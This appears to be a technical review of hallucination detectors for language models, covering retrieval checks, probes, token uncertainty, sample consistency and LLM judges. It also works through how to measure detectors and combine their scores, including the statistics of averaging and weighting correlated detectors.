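# Combining hallucination detectors: methods and evidence

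## How hallucination detectors work and where each kind fails

A large language model writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next token (a word or a piece of one). This process doesn't check whether the text is true, and models regularly produce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or that aren't supported by a document the model was given. A hallucination detector takes an output, or a single claim within it, and returns a score for how likely it is to be a hallucination. The system's operator sets a threshold, and answers that score above it go, for example, to a human reviewer or back to the model for another attempt.

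Hallucination detectors use five main kinds of evidence: outside documents, labelled examples, the model's own token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, and ratings from a language model acting as judge. Combining detectors can help because each kind misses errors that another can catch. How much it helps depends largely on which answers each detector misjudges.

### Two senses of the word

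*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any part of a summary that the input document does not support, even if that part is true. They also introduced the now-standard distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add something a reader cannot verify from it. When a chatbot answers from memory, there is often no source, and the word then usually means a factual error.

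A sentence can be a hallucination in one of these senses but not the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model answers 1998, which is true but unfaithful to the text. A detector that compares the answer with the supplied text should flag it, while one that consults an encyclopaedia should accept it. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), testing factuality requires an outside authority, whereas testing faithfulness requires only the evidence that the model should have used. A detector that does well on one kind of error may therefore not do well on the other.

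An example shows how the five kinds of detector differ. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) sampled three answers to the question "What sport does Masahito Noto play?" All three were "baseball", but the correct answer is football.

### Retrieval-based verification

Suppose the full answer reads: "Masahito Noto plays baseball. He took it up at school." A retrieval-based checker first has a language model split the text into atomic claims, each stating one thing. It then makes each claim self-contained, so the second becomes "Masahito Noto took up baseball at school". Next it searches for evidence; one of the checkers in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) sends each claim to Google and keeps the top five results. Finally, a verifier decides whether the retrieved passages support the claim. A page that lists Noto in a football squad would count against the first claim.

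*LLMpedia* (2026) uses a version of this method, which goes back to the 2023 FActScore metric, and adds two precautions. It searches only for the subject's name, so the wording of the generated text cannot lead the search to pages about baseball. Its verifier also distinguishes "contradicted" from "no evidence found". Without this distinction, every true statement about an obscure person would be wrongly flagged whenever the search found nothing.

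Detectors that check claims against evidence miss hallucinations when the evidence is poor or the verifier accepts claims too easily. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found in its error analysis that verifiers accepted outdated or ambiguous passages. They also approved compound claims because the evidence supported part of them, an error that begins when claims are split carelessly.

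In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) measured failures to find evidence separately from failures to use it. They checked 293 claims with one 9-billion-parameter model, first against tiny document stores in which almost any search would succeed. A single search returned the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that were plainly supported or refuted, and for 33 of them the verifier already had the full evidence in its input. In 15 of those 33 cases the verifier abstained, and in the other 18 it reached a verdict that the program's own consistency rules then overturned. One claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country. The search returned the sentence that refutes it, and the verifier concluded "refuted" in its written reasoning but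 entered "supported" in its verdict field. When the same system had to search full collections, including some twenty million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by a further 17 to 29 points.

The quality of the evidence affects how well a checker detects hallucinations. Detection is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a random hallucination scores as more suspect than a random correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave an evidence checker the full biographical profiles behind a set of questions about scientists, and it scored 0.987. On school arithmetic problems, where no such profile exists, the same checker scored 0.506. Open web search fell between these extremes in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* by Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025). A checker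 that used Google scored 0.672 on trivia answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, below several methods that didn't look anything up.

### Learned classifiers

Trained classifiers replace a hand-written procedure with a model fitted to separate outputs labeled as hallucinated from those labeled as correct. Some classifiers work on text. An entailment classifier, for instance, learns from pairs of sentences whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Given a passage about Noto's football career and the sentence "Noto plays baseball", it should return a high score for contradiction. It needs the passage to do this, and *HalluScan* (2026) notes that its success depends on the quality of the earlier claim splitting and search.

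A probe works on activations, the lists of numbers that a language model computes internally for each token. Kang and colleagues write an early probe, SAPLMA, as p = σ(w·h + b). Here h is the list from one layer of the model, the weights w and the offset b are learned from true and false sentences, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If false statements share a pattern in h, the probe can flag "baseball" without a search and with almost no extra computation. The user needs labelled examples and access to the model's activations.

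Probes do well when their training data resemble the data they are used on. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. On question answering with Llama 3.1 8B, the probe SAPLMA reached an AUROC of 0.810, against 0.737 for the best detector that used only output text. But SAPLMA had been trained on part of each dataset and was tested on the rest.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading a detector's benchmark score can be. It examines RAGTruth, a human-labelled set of answers covering question answering, summarisation and turning data records into prose. For one Llama model, annotators had marked 86% of the data-to-prose outputs as hallucinated, but only 46% of the summaries. A rule that flagged every data-to-prose output and nothing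 else scored 0.712, compared with 0.704 for SAPLMA and 0.733 for a much more elaborate detector. A simple probe that scored 0.795 on RAGTruth dropped to 0.514 on a different question-answering set. Such detectors flag correct answers in a format that was mostly wrong in training, and miss hallucinations that look like nothing in the training data.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on different tasks mostly learn nearly unrelated directions in activation space, and that they transfer only where those directions happen to align. Changing the model that wrote the text matters less. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes lost only about 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC when they were applied to another model's output. Transfer between similar tasks can also work. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan,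 Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on science questions and tested it on trivia. On errors that varied from sample to sample, it scored 0.899, against 0.927 for a probe trained on trivia. Probes are therefore not always near-random outside their training data, but a user cannot count on good transfer without testing for it.

### Token uncertainty

A model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and a low one means that other continuations had a real chance. Take the answer "He plays baseball", with illustrative probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.50 for its three words. Their product is 0.43. Every further word would shrink that product, so a long answer would look doubtful merely for being long. Length normalisation removes the effect by averaging the logarithms:

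score = (1/L) · Σ log P(token *l* | question, earlier tokens),

where L is the number of tokens. For the example the score is −0.28, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.75 per word. The sport is the one word that matters, and two safe words have partly hidden its 0.50. Some refinements therefore give more weight to the tokens that carry the answer.

Entropy uses the probabilities of the alternatives as well as that of the chosen token. At one position, it is H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over all possible tokens v. If baseball, football and basketball have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.03. If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it is 0.11. Kang and colleagues also describe a version for whole answers, which samples several answers, averages their length-normalised scores and reverses the sign.

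Token-level methods require token probabilities, which some commercial services withhold. Their false alarms typically come from wording. A model might split its probability among "football", "soccer" and "association football", and each would look uncertain although all three give the same correct answer. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) reports that token-level methods tend to flag too much, especially where hallucinations are rare or the text is full of names.

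Uncertainty scores typically miss wrong answers to which the model assigns high probability. If training has strongly associated Noto's name with baseball, the score will indicate low uncertainty even though the answer is wrong. The same failure occurs with facts that change over time. Kang and colleagues give the example of asking how many goals Messi has scored this year. The correct answer changes, but the model's answer and its uncertainty score still reflect the training data.

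### Consistency

A consistency detector samples several answers to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and compares their meanings. Suppose ten samples give baseball six times, football three times and basketball once. Of the 45 possible pairs of answers, 18 agree and 27 do not, so the disagreement is 0.6. Many methods use an entailment classifier and count two answers as agreeing if each entails the other. This groups "soccer" with "association football" and removes most false alarms caused by varied wording. The method needs only output text, but it has to generate the extra answers. Li and colleagues compared the resources that different methods use and found that those generating repeated answers consistently needed more.

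False alarms still occur when a question has several right answers. A model asked to name a film scored by Ennio Morricone could give ten different titles, all of them correct.

Detectors that compare samples typically miss errors that the model repeats, as in the actual Noto case, where every sample was "baseball". Darshan and colleagues split the errors of four models into those with a dominant repeated answer and those without one. Disagreement between samples separated the varying errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96, but for repeated errors the AUROC was 0.34 to 0.55, which is near or below chance. Part of this gap is circular, because the study used agreement between samples both to define the groups and to score the answers. With measures of variation that were not used to define the groups, the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29, but varying errors were still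 easier to detect in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. Repeated errors made up 16% to 77% of all errors, depending on the model and dataset.

Tan and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting an error as repeated only if all 15 samples matched the original answer. They tested semantic entropy, a consistency score that also uses token probabilities, on science questions with Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 0.882 on varying errors and 0.461 on repeated ones. Lowering the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, makes the samples agree whether or not the answer is right.

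### LLM judges

The last kind of detector gives a language model the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is correct. This judge may be a different model or the one that wrote the answer. There are two common ways for a model to rate its own answer. In P(True), the detector asks the model whether its answer is true and reads the probability of the token "True". In verbalised confidence, the model writes a number from 0 to 100. A judge needs no labels or documents, only one more model call, though P(True) also needs access to token probabilities.

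The judge cannot reliably assess claims about things it does not know. It may reject a true statement about a minor footballer because its training data hardly mention him, and it will approve the answer "baseball" if it would have given that answer itself. *HalluScan* says more generally that the method inherits the judge's own tendency to hallucinate. Giving the judge documents does not eliminate all the false alarms. Pavlíček and colleagues gave the same evidence to ten judges from eight model families and still saw abstentions that seemed unwarranted, although they had not verified that the evidence in that test was sufficient.

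Studies disagree on how far a model's stated confidence can be trusted. Li and colleagues found it weak with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, where it averaged an AUROC of 0.580 across tasks, while three consistency detectors scored between 0.679 and 0.693. Kang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence scored 0.836 on trivia, slightly ahead of semantic entropy at 0.813, but only 0.652 on arithmetic. The model and the task seem to matter more than the technique. Both models are far weaker than the best of 2026.

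### Measuring a detector

AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of one hallucination and one correct answer, in which the detector gives the hallucination the higher score. If two hallucinations score 0.9 and 0.4 and two correct answers score 0.6 and 0.2, the hallucination scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC requires no threshold because it depends only on the ranking. When tasks are pooled, a detector can raise its AUROC by recognising which tasks are error-prone, as the RAGTruth result showed. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), a study of probes on the activations of a separate observer model, one probe scored 0.894 with all tasks pooled and 0.859 as an average over single tasks.

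Using a detector requires picking a threshold, so the false positive rate at a fixed detection rate is more informative than AUROC. If catching 95% of hallucinations means flagging 400 of 1,000 correct answers, the false positive rate at 95% detection is 40%. A detector with a respectable AUROC can still have a false positive rate too high for practical use.

The prediction-rejection ratio measures what a user gains by discarding the most suspect answers first. One plots the accuracy of the remaining answers as more and more are thrown out, takes the area under that curve, and places it on a scale where random discarding is 0 and perfect discarding is 1:

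PRR = (area of detector − area of random) / (area of perfect − area of random).

With areas of 0.75, 0.60 and 0.90, the ratio is 0.5. This ratio can rank detectors differently from AUROC. On trivia answers from Llama 3, Kang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.780 for a consistency method and 0.763 for a token-weighting method, but the token-weighting method had the better ratio, 0.635 against 0.590.

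Calibration error measures how far a score, read as a probability, is from actual accuracy. It is calculated by grouping answers into bands of stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. If a model is always 95% confident but right half the time, the error is 0.45. Darshan and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.52 on trivia for LLaDA, a model that fills in its text by repeated refinement. Its mean confidence was 0.951 for correct answers and 0.950 for wrong ones.

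A detector can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. The probes in *Grounding Probes* still ranked answers well on a new question-answering set, scoring 0.837 to 0.943, but the default alarm threshold of 0.5 no longer suited the data. The threshold was also unreliable on familiar data, where F1, which balances the share of alarms that are right against the share of hallucinations caught, was 0.763 overall but about 0.40 for two text generators that hallucinated only a tenth of the time. Any rule that merges two detectors' scores has to account for the same shifts in calibration.

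### Choosing detectors by how they fail

| Detector | Needs | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-based verification | Documents and a search step | True claim that no retrieved page mentions | False claim with outdated or partial support |
| Learned classifier | Labelled examples; for a probe, activations too | Correct answer in a format that was mostly wrong in training | Hallucination unlike those in training |
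| Token uncertainty | Token probabilities | Correct answer with many possible wordings | Wrong answer with high probability |
| Consistency | Several extra answers | Question with several right answers | Same wrong answer every time |
| LLM judge | An extra model call | True statement outside the judge's knowledge | Error that the judge shares |

The last three misses can easily occur on the same answer. If a model gives "baseball" a probability of 0.98, nearly every sample will say baseball, because sampling draws on those same probabilities, and the model will probably approve the answer when asked to rate it. Tan and colleagues found throughout their results that detectors did worse on repeated errors than on varying ones. On science questions with Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC fell from 0.819 to 0.633 for token probability, from 0.763 to 0.625 for P(True), and from 0.925 to 0.792 for a probe. External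 sources, such as a football squad list on the web, don't depend on the model's probabilities.

Tong and colleagues connect such patterns to the causes of error. A model may lack the fact, may have learned a wrong one, may know the right one but be led to another answer by some detail of the question, or may waver between lines of reasoning. Comparing samples suits cases of wavering, while wrong knowledge calls for outside evidence. Their scores broadly support the idea that no family of detectors is best everywhere. A sample-comparison method scored 0.790 on arithmetic but 0.593 on questions about scientists for which the model demonstrably had the knowledge. However, the researchers assigned the causes afterwards, partly using separate tests of what the model knew, so a running system cannot use the scheme to choose a detector for a new answer.

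Alansari and Luqman conclude that no single kind of detector suffices, but they argue that combining methods with similar failure modes may not improve robustness. Their main example is combining token uncertainty with consistency, since both struggle when a model is confidently wrong. They add that the best method to add depends on the task, because signals from inside the model are more useful for summaries of a given document, while retrieval matters more for open questions about the world. If they are right, a consistency detector should gain more on such open questions from a search engine than from the model's token probabilities.

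## What it means for two detectors to complement each other

Alansari and Luqman advise against pairing detectors with similar failure modes, and following that advice requires a way to measure how similar the failures are. Two detectors complement each other to the degree that each correctly judges answers that the other misjudges. A correct judgment means flagging a hallucination or passing a correct answer, so the definition covers both false alarms and misses.

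Detectors that use different methods may not complement each other. For example, token probability and consistency checks both miss errors that a model repeats confidently. In *Classifier Combination for Improved Lexical Disambiguation*, Brill and Wu worried that part-of-speech taggers, which label each word as a noun, a verb and so on, might all have learned the same thing. The taggers used very different learning algorithms but looked at nearly the same clues in the neighbouring words. Conversely, two retrieval-based checkers that run identical code could complement each other well if one searches medical journals and the other searches newspapers.

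Some researchers say that two decision-makers complement each other when they perform better together than either does alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that a person who takes advice from a more accurate AI system can improve simply by copying it. The more interesting case is a pair that outperforms both the person and the system. By the same standard, combined detectors should beat the better of the two, since using that one alone already beats the weaker one.

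### Three measures on a table of 100 answers

Suppose detectors A and B each give a verdict on the same 100 answers, and someone who knows the truth marks the verdicts.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| A wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

*Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of detectors using three measures calculated directly from such a table.

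The disagreement rate is the share of answers on which exactly one detector is right:

disagreement = (20 + 10) / 100 = 0.30.

Because there are only two possible verdicts, this is also how often the verdicts differ.

The oracle gain uses an imaginary rule, the oracle, that picks the right detector whenever at least one of them is right. It is the oracle's accuracy minus that of the better detector:

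oracle gain = (60 + 20 + 10) / 100 − 0.80 = 0.10.

The error-correction rate is the share of one detector's errors on which the other is right. Detector B is right on 10 of detector A's 20 errors, a rate of 0.50, and A is right on 20 of B's 30 errors, a rate of 0.67. Su and colleagues average the two rates, which gives 0.58.

Only B's ability to correct A's errors matters for beating A. The oracle gain equals the better detector's error rate times the fraction of those errors that the weaker detector corrects, which here is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. The rate at which A corrects B's errors shows only how much someone using B would gain by switching to A.

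Both detectors are wrong on the remaining ten answers. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, call this share the double fault. If A and B erred independently, they would both be wrong on about 6 answers (0.20 × 0.30 × 100), so they fail together more often than they would by chance.

The measures can rank pairs of detectors differently. In Su and colleagues' experiments, pairs of evidence-based verifiers disagreed on 37.9% of answers, and pairs of detectors that rely on the model's own signals disagreed on 31.5%. Yet the verifier pairs had a smaller oracle gain, 0.102 versus 0.118. Pairs that mixed the two kinds scored highest on all three measures.

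### How a useless detector can score well

If a coin toss replaces B, it will be right on about half of the answers that A gets right and half of those that A gets wrong, so the four cells become 40, 40, 10 and 10. The disagreement rate rises from 0.30 to 0.50 and the average error-correction rate from 0.58 to 0.65, while the oracle gain stays at 0.10. By these measures, the coin toss complements A at least as well as a detector with 70% accuracy does.

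A detector that reverses every verdict of A contains no information that A lacks, but it looks even better as a complement. It disagrees with A every time, corrects all of A's errors, and has an oracle gain of 0.20.

The same distortion appears in real data. The best of Brill and Wu's taggers mislabelled 3.17% of words. The crudest, which gave each word its most common label regardless of context, mislabelled 6.74%. The best tagger corrected 69.4% of the crude one's errors, and the crude one corrected 34.9% of the best one's, for an average of 52%. A third tagger was nearly as accurate as the best. The best tagger corrected 41.7% of its errors, and it corrected 37.7% of the best one's, for an average of 40%. By this average, the crude tagger is the better partner for the best one, although the third tagger offered the larger oracle gain.

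*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) measures disagreement between two detectors only on hallucinated answers, so that differing false alarms do not inflate it. It sets each detector's threshold to maximise the detection rate minus the false positive rate. On trivia answers from Llama 3 8B, the best token-probability detector and the best LLM judge had AUROCs of 0.791 and 0.844, and they disagreed on 24% of the hallucinations. On unanswerable questions put to GPT-4o, the best detectors of the same two kinds were close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.483 and 0.528, and they disagreed on 33% of the hallucinations. The comparison is loose because the models and questions differ, but it shows that two detectors can disagree often even when both perform close to chance.

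### Why the oracle gain is only a ceiling

A real rule can use only the detectors' outputs, without the true labels available to the oracle. A and B disagree on 30 answers, and A is right on 20 of them. Always choosing A's verdict when they disagree gives 80 right verdicts in total, the same as using A alone. To do better, a rule needs some sign of which disagreements B gets right.

Knowing which detector flagged the answer may provide one. Suppose A alone flags 15 of the 30 answers and B alone flags the other 15. If A is right on 14 of the first group and 6 of the second, where B is right on the other 9, flagging every answer that either detector flags gives 60 + 14 + 9 = 83 right verdicts. If A is right on 10 in each group, no rule that settles the disagreements from the verdicts alone can get more than 80 right. Both cases have the same table and the same oracle gain of 0.10.

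Brill and Wu measured how close actual rules for combining taggers came to the best possible result. An oracle choosing among their three most accurate taggers would have removed 48.8% of the best tagger's errors. Majority voting removed 6.9%. Their best learned rule, which used the neighbouring words and all the taggers' outputs to decide which tagger to trust, removed 10.4%, about a fifth as many as the oracle. They warn that a high error-correction rate does not by itself mean that combining taggers will help.

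Majority voting can even be less accurate than each classifier alone. Kuncheva and Whitaker give an example with three classifiers, each right on 18 of 30 objects. At least one classifier is right on every object, so an oracle that always picked a correct classifier would be right on all 30. The majority vote is right on only 17, because on the other 13 objects two wrong classifiers outvote the right one.

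### Diversity and accuracy in classifier ensembles

Machine-learning researchers have long studied these questions for ensembles, which are groups of classifiers whose outputs are combined. They usually call the differences among an ensemble's members "diversity". Kuncheva and Whitaker note that diversity has no strict definition, and they tested how well ten proposed measures of it predict the benefit of combining classifiers.

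In artificial data where all members had about the same accuracy and every pair was about equally dependent, the rank correlation between diversity and majority voting's gain over the best member was between 0.94 and 0.99. Kuncheva and Whitaker then dropped the requirement of equal dependence and enumerated all 563 possible teams of three classifiers that are each right on 18 of 30 objects. The correlations fell to between 0.51 and 0.74, but each diversity measure still had a threshold above which majority voting was certain to beat the best member.

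The relationship was much weaker with real classifiers. Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 teams of three to separate benign from malignant breast tumours, giving each member a different subset of ten measurements. The measures' correlations with majority voting's gain over the best member were only 0.17 to 0.38 in size. The correlation for the double fault had the wrong sign, as teams with more shared errors gained slightly more, perhaps because weaker teams had more room to improve. The researchers concluded that the measures had "no useful predictive value" in this experiment. They add that the gains were small, which may have made them hard to predict, and that other ways of building ensembles could show a stronger link. Two further datasets gave similar results.

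Shipp and Kuncheva compared ten measures with ten combination methods on two datasets. Only the double fault and a measure of how unevenly difficulty is spread over the cases tracked any of the methods reasonably well. Shipp and Kuncheva had expected this because both measures are indirectly tied to accuracy.

The link is weak partly because the same amount of diversity can help or hurt. Kuncheva and Whitaker give the example of a team of three classifiers, two always right and one always wrong, whose majority vote is always right. If two are always wrong instead, the majority is always wrong, yet a measure based on how evenly the votes split gives both teams the highest possible diversity. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) show more generally, in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, that when verdicts are scored only as right or wrong, the effect of diversity depends on the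 distribution of the true labels.

For other ways of measuring error, including squared error, Wood and colleagues prove exact formulas in which diversity appears alongside bias (systematic error) and variance (sensitivity to the training data). They conclude that designers should trade diversity off against the other two terms and not simply maximise it. The idea is easiest to see for one answer and two scores:

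error of the average = average error of the members − spread of the members around their average.

Suppose the answer is a hallucination, so the ideal score is 1, and the detectors return 0.9 and 0.5. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.13. Their average score is 0.7, which has a squared error of 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is the spread, the mean squared distance of the two scores from their average. Because the spread can never be negative, the average score's squared error is never larger than the detectors' mean squared error. But in this example it is still much larger than the better detector's error of 0.01.

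### When averaging two scores helps

A simple model shows when the average beats the better detector. Suppose each detector's scores are normally distributed with variance 1 within each class, correct answers and hallucinations. The class separations, d₁ and d₂, are how much higher detectors 1 and 2 score hallucinations than correct answers on average. Let r be the correlation between the two detectors' scores within each class. It measures how much the detectors err together, for example by both giving unusually high scores to the same correct answers.

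The average of the two scores separates the class means by (d₁ + d₂)/2. Its variance within a class is (1 + 1 + 2r)/4 = (1 + r)/2. Dividing the distance by the square root of the variance puts the result on the same scale as d₁ and d₂:

d_average = (d₁ + d₂) / √(2(1 + r)).

AUROC follows from the separation. The difference between a random hallucination's score and a random correct answer's score has mean d and variance 2, so the hallucination scores higher with probability

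AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below x. A separation of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.76.

If two detectors each have a separation of 1 and r = 0, their average has a separation of 2/√2 = 1.41 and an AUROC of 0.84. If r = 0.8, the separation is 2/√3.6 = 1.05 and the AUROC is 0.77, which hardly justifies running the extra detector. If the second detector is instead uninformative and uncorrelated with the first, averaging adds only noise, and the separation drops to 1/√2 = 0.71 and the AUROC to 0.69.

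Setting d_average greater than d₁ and rearranging gives the condition for beating detector 1, if it is the better of the two:

d₂/d₁ > √(2(1 + r)) − 1.

| Correlation r | AUROC of the average of two 0.76 detectors | Smallest d₂/d₁ at which averaging helps | The same limit as an AUROC, if the better detector has 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
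| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Averaging highly correlated detectors therefore helps only if they are almost equally good, and even then the gain is small. The r = 0 case also appears in research on joint decisions by two people. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* uses a model in which a pair's sensitivity is (s₁ + s₂)/√2, where s₁ and s₂ are the sensitivities of its members. The pair outperforms its better member only if the weaker member's sensitivity is more than 0.41 times the stronger member's, the same limit as for uncorrelated detectors.

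### The best weights

A weighted sum can avoid the damage that a plain average does. Su and Liu (1993), in *Linear-Combinations of Multiple Diagnostic Markers*, studied the same problem for medical tests. For normal scores whose covariances are proportional in the two classes, they note that a classical method, Fisher's linear discriminant, gives the linear combination with the highest detection rate at every false positive rate. In the model above, its weights are proportional to

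w₁ = d₁ − r·d₂ and w₂ = d₂ − r·d₁,

and the separation D of the weighted sum satisfies

D² = d₁² + (d₂ − r·d₁)² / (1 − r²).

The last term is the second detector's contribution. It is zero when d₂ = r·d₁, as is w₂. In that case the second detector separates the classes only as well as expected from its correlation with the first, so it adds nothing once the first score is known.

The effect of correlation is clearest when each detector's separation is held fixed. Suppose the better detector has a separation of 1 (an AUROC of 0.76) and the weaker one has a separation of 0.5 (an AUROC of 0.64).

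| Correlation r | AUROC of the plain average | Best weights (better : weaker) | AUROC with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 2 : 1 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1 : 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 2 : −1 | 0.79 |

At r = 0.8 the best rule subtracts the weaker score. This makes sense if the weaker score mostly tracks a disturbance that affects both scores. For example, two uncertainty scores may both rise when an answer could be worded in many ways, whether it is true or false. A score that reacts mainly to the variety of wordings would be a poor detector on its own, but subtracting it from the better score would remove some false alarms. More correlation between the scores is therefore harmful only up to a point.

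Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, found the same turning point for people and neural networks classifying images. In their model, raising the correlation lowers the pair's accuracy only while the correlation is below the ratio of the weaker member's strength to the stronger's. They tested the model on 4,800 noisy images, which 145 people and five networks sorted into 16 categories. The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

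Despite that low correlation, a person paired with a network beat both two people and two networks only when the person and the network were similarly accurate. A person paired with AlexNet, a weak network, did not always beat two people. Steyvers and colleagues calculated that even a correlation of zero would allow only a larger gap in accuracy, not an unlimited one.

### Where the model breaks down

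Real detector scores are often far from normally distributed. A consistency score from five samples can take only a few values, and a model that states its confidence as a number may keep returning 90 or 95. Liu, Liu and Halabi warn in *A min–max combination of biomarkers to improve diagnostic accuracy* that weights derived for normally distributed scores can lose much of their efficiency on other distributions.

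A single r may also fail to show that two detectors miss the same errors. Suppose 60% of hallucinations vary from sample to sample and 40% repeat. Two detectors each have an AUROC of 0.93 on the varying ones and 0.50 on the repeated ones, or 0.76 overall, and their remaining errors are independent within each group. Averaging their scores raises the AUROC on varying errors to 0.98, but the overall AUROC rises only to 0.79, compared with the 0.84 that the simple model gives for two uncorrelated detectors. Adding more such detectors can't raise it above 0.80, because the repeated errors still rank at chance. The two detectors' scores have a correlation of 0.52 among hallucinations and none among correct answers.

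The correlation has to be computed separately among correct answers and among hallucinations. Any two working detectors give higher scores to hallucinations, so their scores correlate when the classes are pooled. For example, if half the answers are hallucinations, two detectors with separations of 1 and r = 0 have a pooled correlation of 0.20. Someone who used 0.20 as r would underestimate the benefit of averaging the detectors.

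The best weights depend on d₁, d₂ and r, which the operator must estimate from labelled answers. These values can change under distribution shift, a difference between the tuning data and the data in use. For example, the separation of Dubanowska and colleagues' simple probe almost disappeared on new data. If one of two independent detectors that each score 0.76 lost its separation in this way, their equal-weight average would drop from 0.84 to about 0.69, below the other detector alone. Negative weights carry a similar risk. The 2 : −1 rule in the table scores 0.79 when r is 0.8, but would score 0.68 if the correlation vanished in use.

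## Rules for combining detector scores

The weighted sums above assume that both scores have the same spread within each class, but real detectors return numbers on unrelated scales. A token score might run from 0 to 8 and a consistency score from 0 to 1, while an LLM judge might rate answers from 0 to 100, with high ratings meaning "correct". A combination rule must either make these scores comparable before merging them or merge only the detectors' yes-or-no verdicts. The simplest rules need few or no labelled answers, whereas a trained ensemble learns its rule from many.

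### Rescaling and averaging

Reehorst and Schniter (2025) point out in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, a study of how to spot unusual images, that when scores are simply added, the larger ones can overwhelm the smaller ones, whether or not they are more informative. For example, if a judge rates suspicion from 0 to 100 and a disagreement score runs from 0 to 1, moving from no disagreement to full disagreement changes the sum by only as much as one point of the judge's rating.

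The usual remedy is min–max rescaling. After reversing any score for which high means "correct", one computes

rescaled score = (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum),

taking the minimum and maximum from a reference set of earlier outputs. This set needs no labels. A token score of 2 on a range of 0 to 8 becomes 0.25, a suspicion of 60 on a range of 20 to 100 becomes 0.50, and their average is 0.375.

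A single extreme score in the reference set can distort the scale. If one token score is 80, ordinary token scores between 0 and 8 shrink to between 0 and 0.1 and barely affect the average. Dividing by the standard deviation reduces this problem, and replacing each score with its rank in the reference set removes it.

Averaging assumes that a 0.1 difference in score represents about the same amount of evidence from every detector, and that low scores should offset high ones. This reduces the effect of one detector's false alarms, but it also hides hallucinations that only one detector flags. For example, if one detector scores a hallucination 1.0 and five others score it 0.1, the average is 0.25, which is lower than the average for a correct answer that all six score 0.3.

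### Taking the maximum

The maximum rule keeps only the highest rescaled score. In this example, it gives the hallucination a score of 1.0 and the correct answer 0.3. It suits detectors that each specialise in one kind of error and rarely give high scores to correct answers.

The drawback is that false alarms increase with every detector added. If six independent detectors each score 5% of correct answers above 0.9, then 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26% of correct answers will score above 0.9 on at least one detector. The noisiest detector can also determine most of the ranking.

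### How the choice of rule affected translation checking

*Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation* (Himmi, Staerman and colleagues, 2024) compares three rules for combining the same detector scores. The paper's own rule, STARE, averages the scores after min–max rescaling. The other two rules are taking the maximum and using an isolation forest, an algorithm that splits the data at random and treats points as anomalies if they can be isolated in few splits.

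External detectors used separate models to estimate translation quality or to compare the meaning of the source and the translation. Internal detectors used the translation model's token probabilities, its attention patterns, or how much the source sentence contributed to the output. Individual detectors had different strengths. For example, CometKiwi, a quality estimator, readily detected translations that repeat a phrase over and over, which detectors based on source contribution or sentence similarity had difficulty detecting.

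The first dataset, LfaN-Hall, has 3,415 German-to-English translations, about 8% of which are hallucinations. The second, HalOmi, covers ten translation directions, and nearly 35% of its translations are hallucinations. The table gives AUROC on a scale of 0 to 100, with the false positive rate at 90% detection in brackets.

| Detector or rule | LfaN-Hall | HalOmi |
|---|---|---|
| LaBSE, the single detector with the best AUROC | 91.7 (26.9%) | 88.8 (35.0%) |
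| Average of all detectors (STARE) | 94.1 (17.1%) | 91.2 (28.9%) |
| Maximum | 91.6 (26.4%) | 80.7 (41.5%) |
| Isolation forest | 92.8 (23.9%) | 76.3 (56.3%) |

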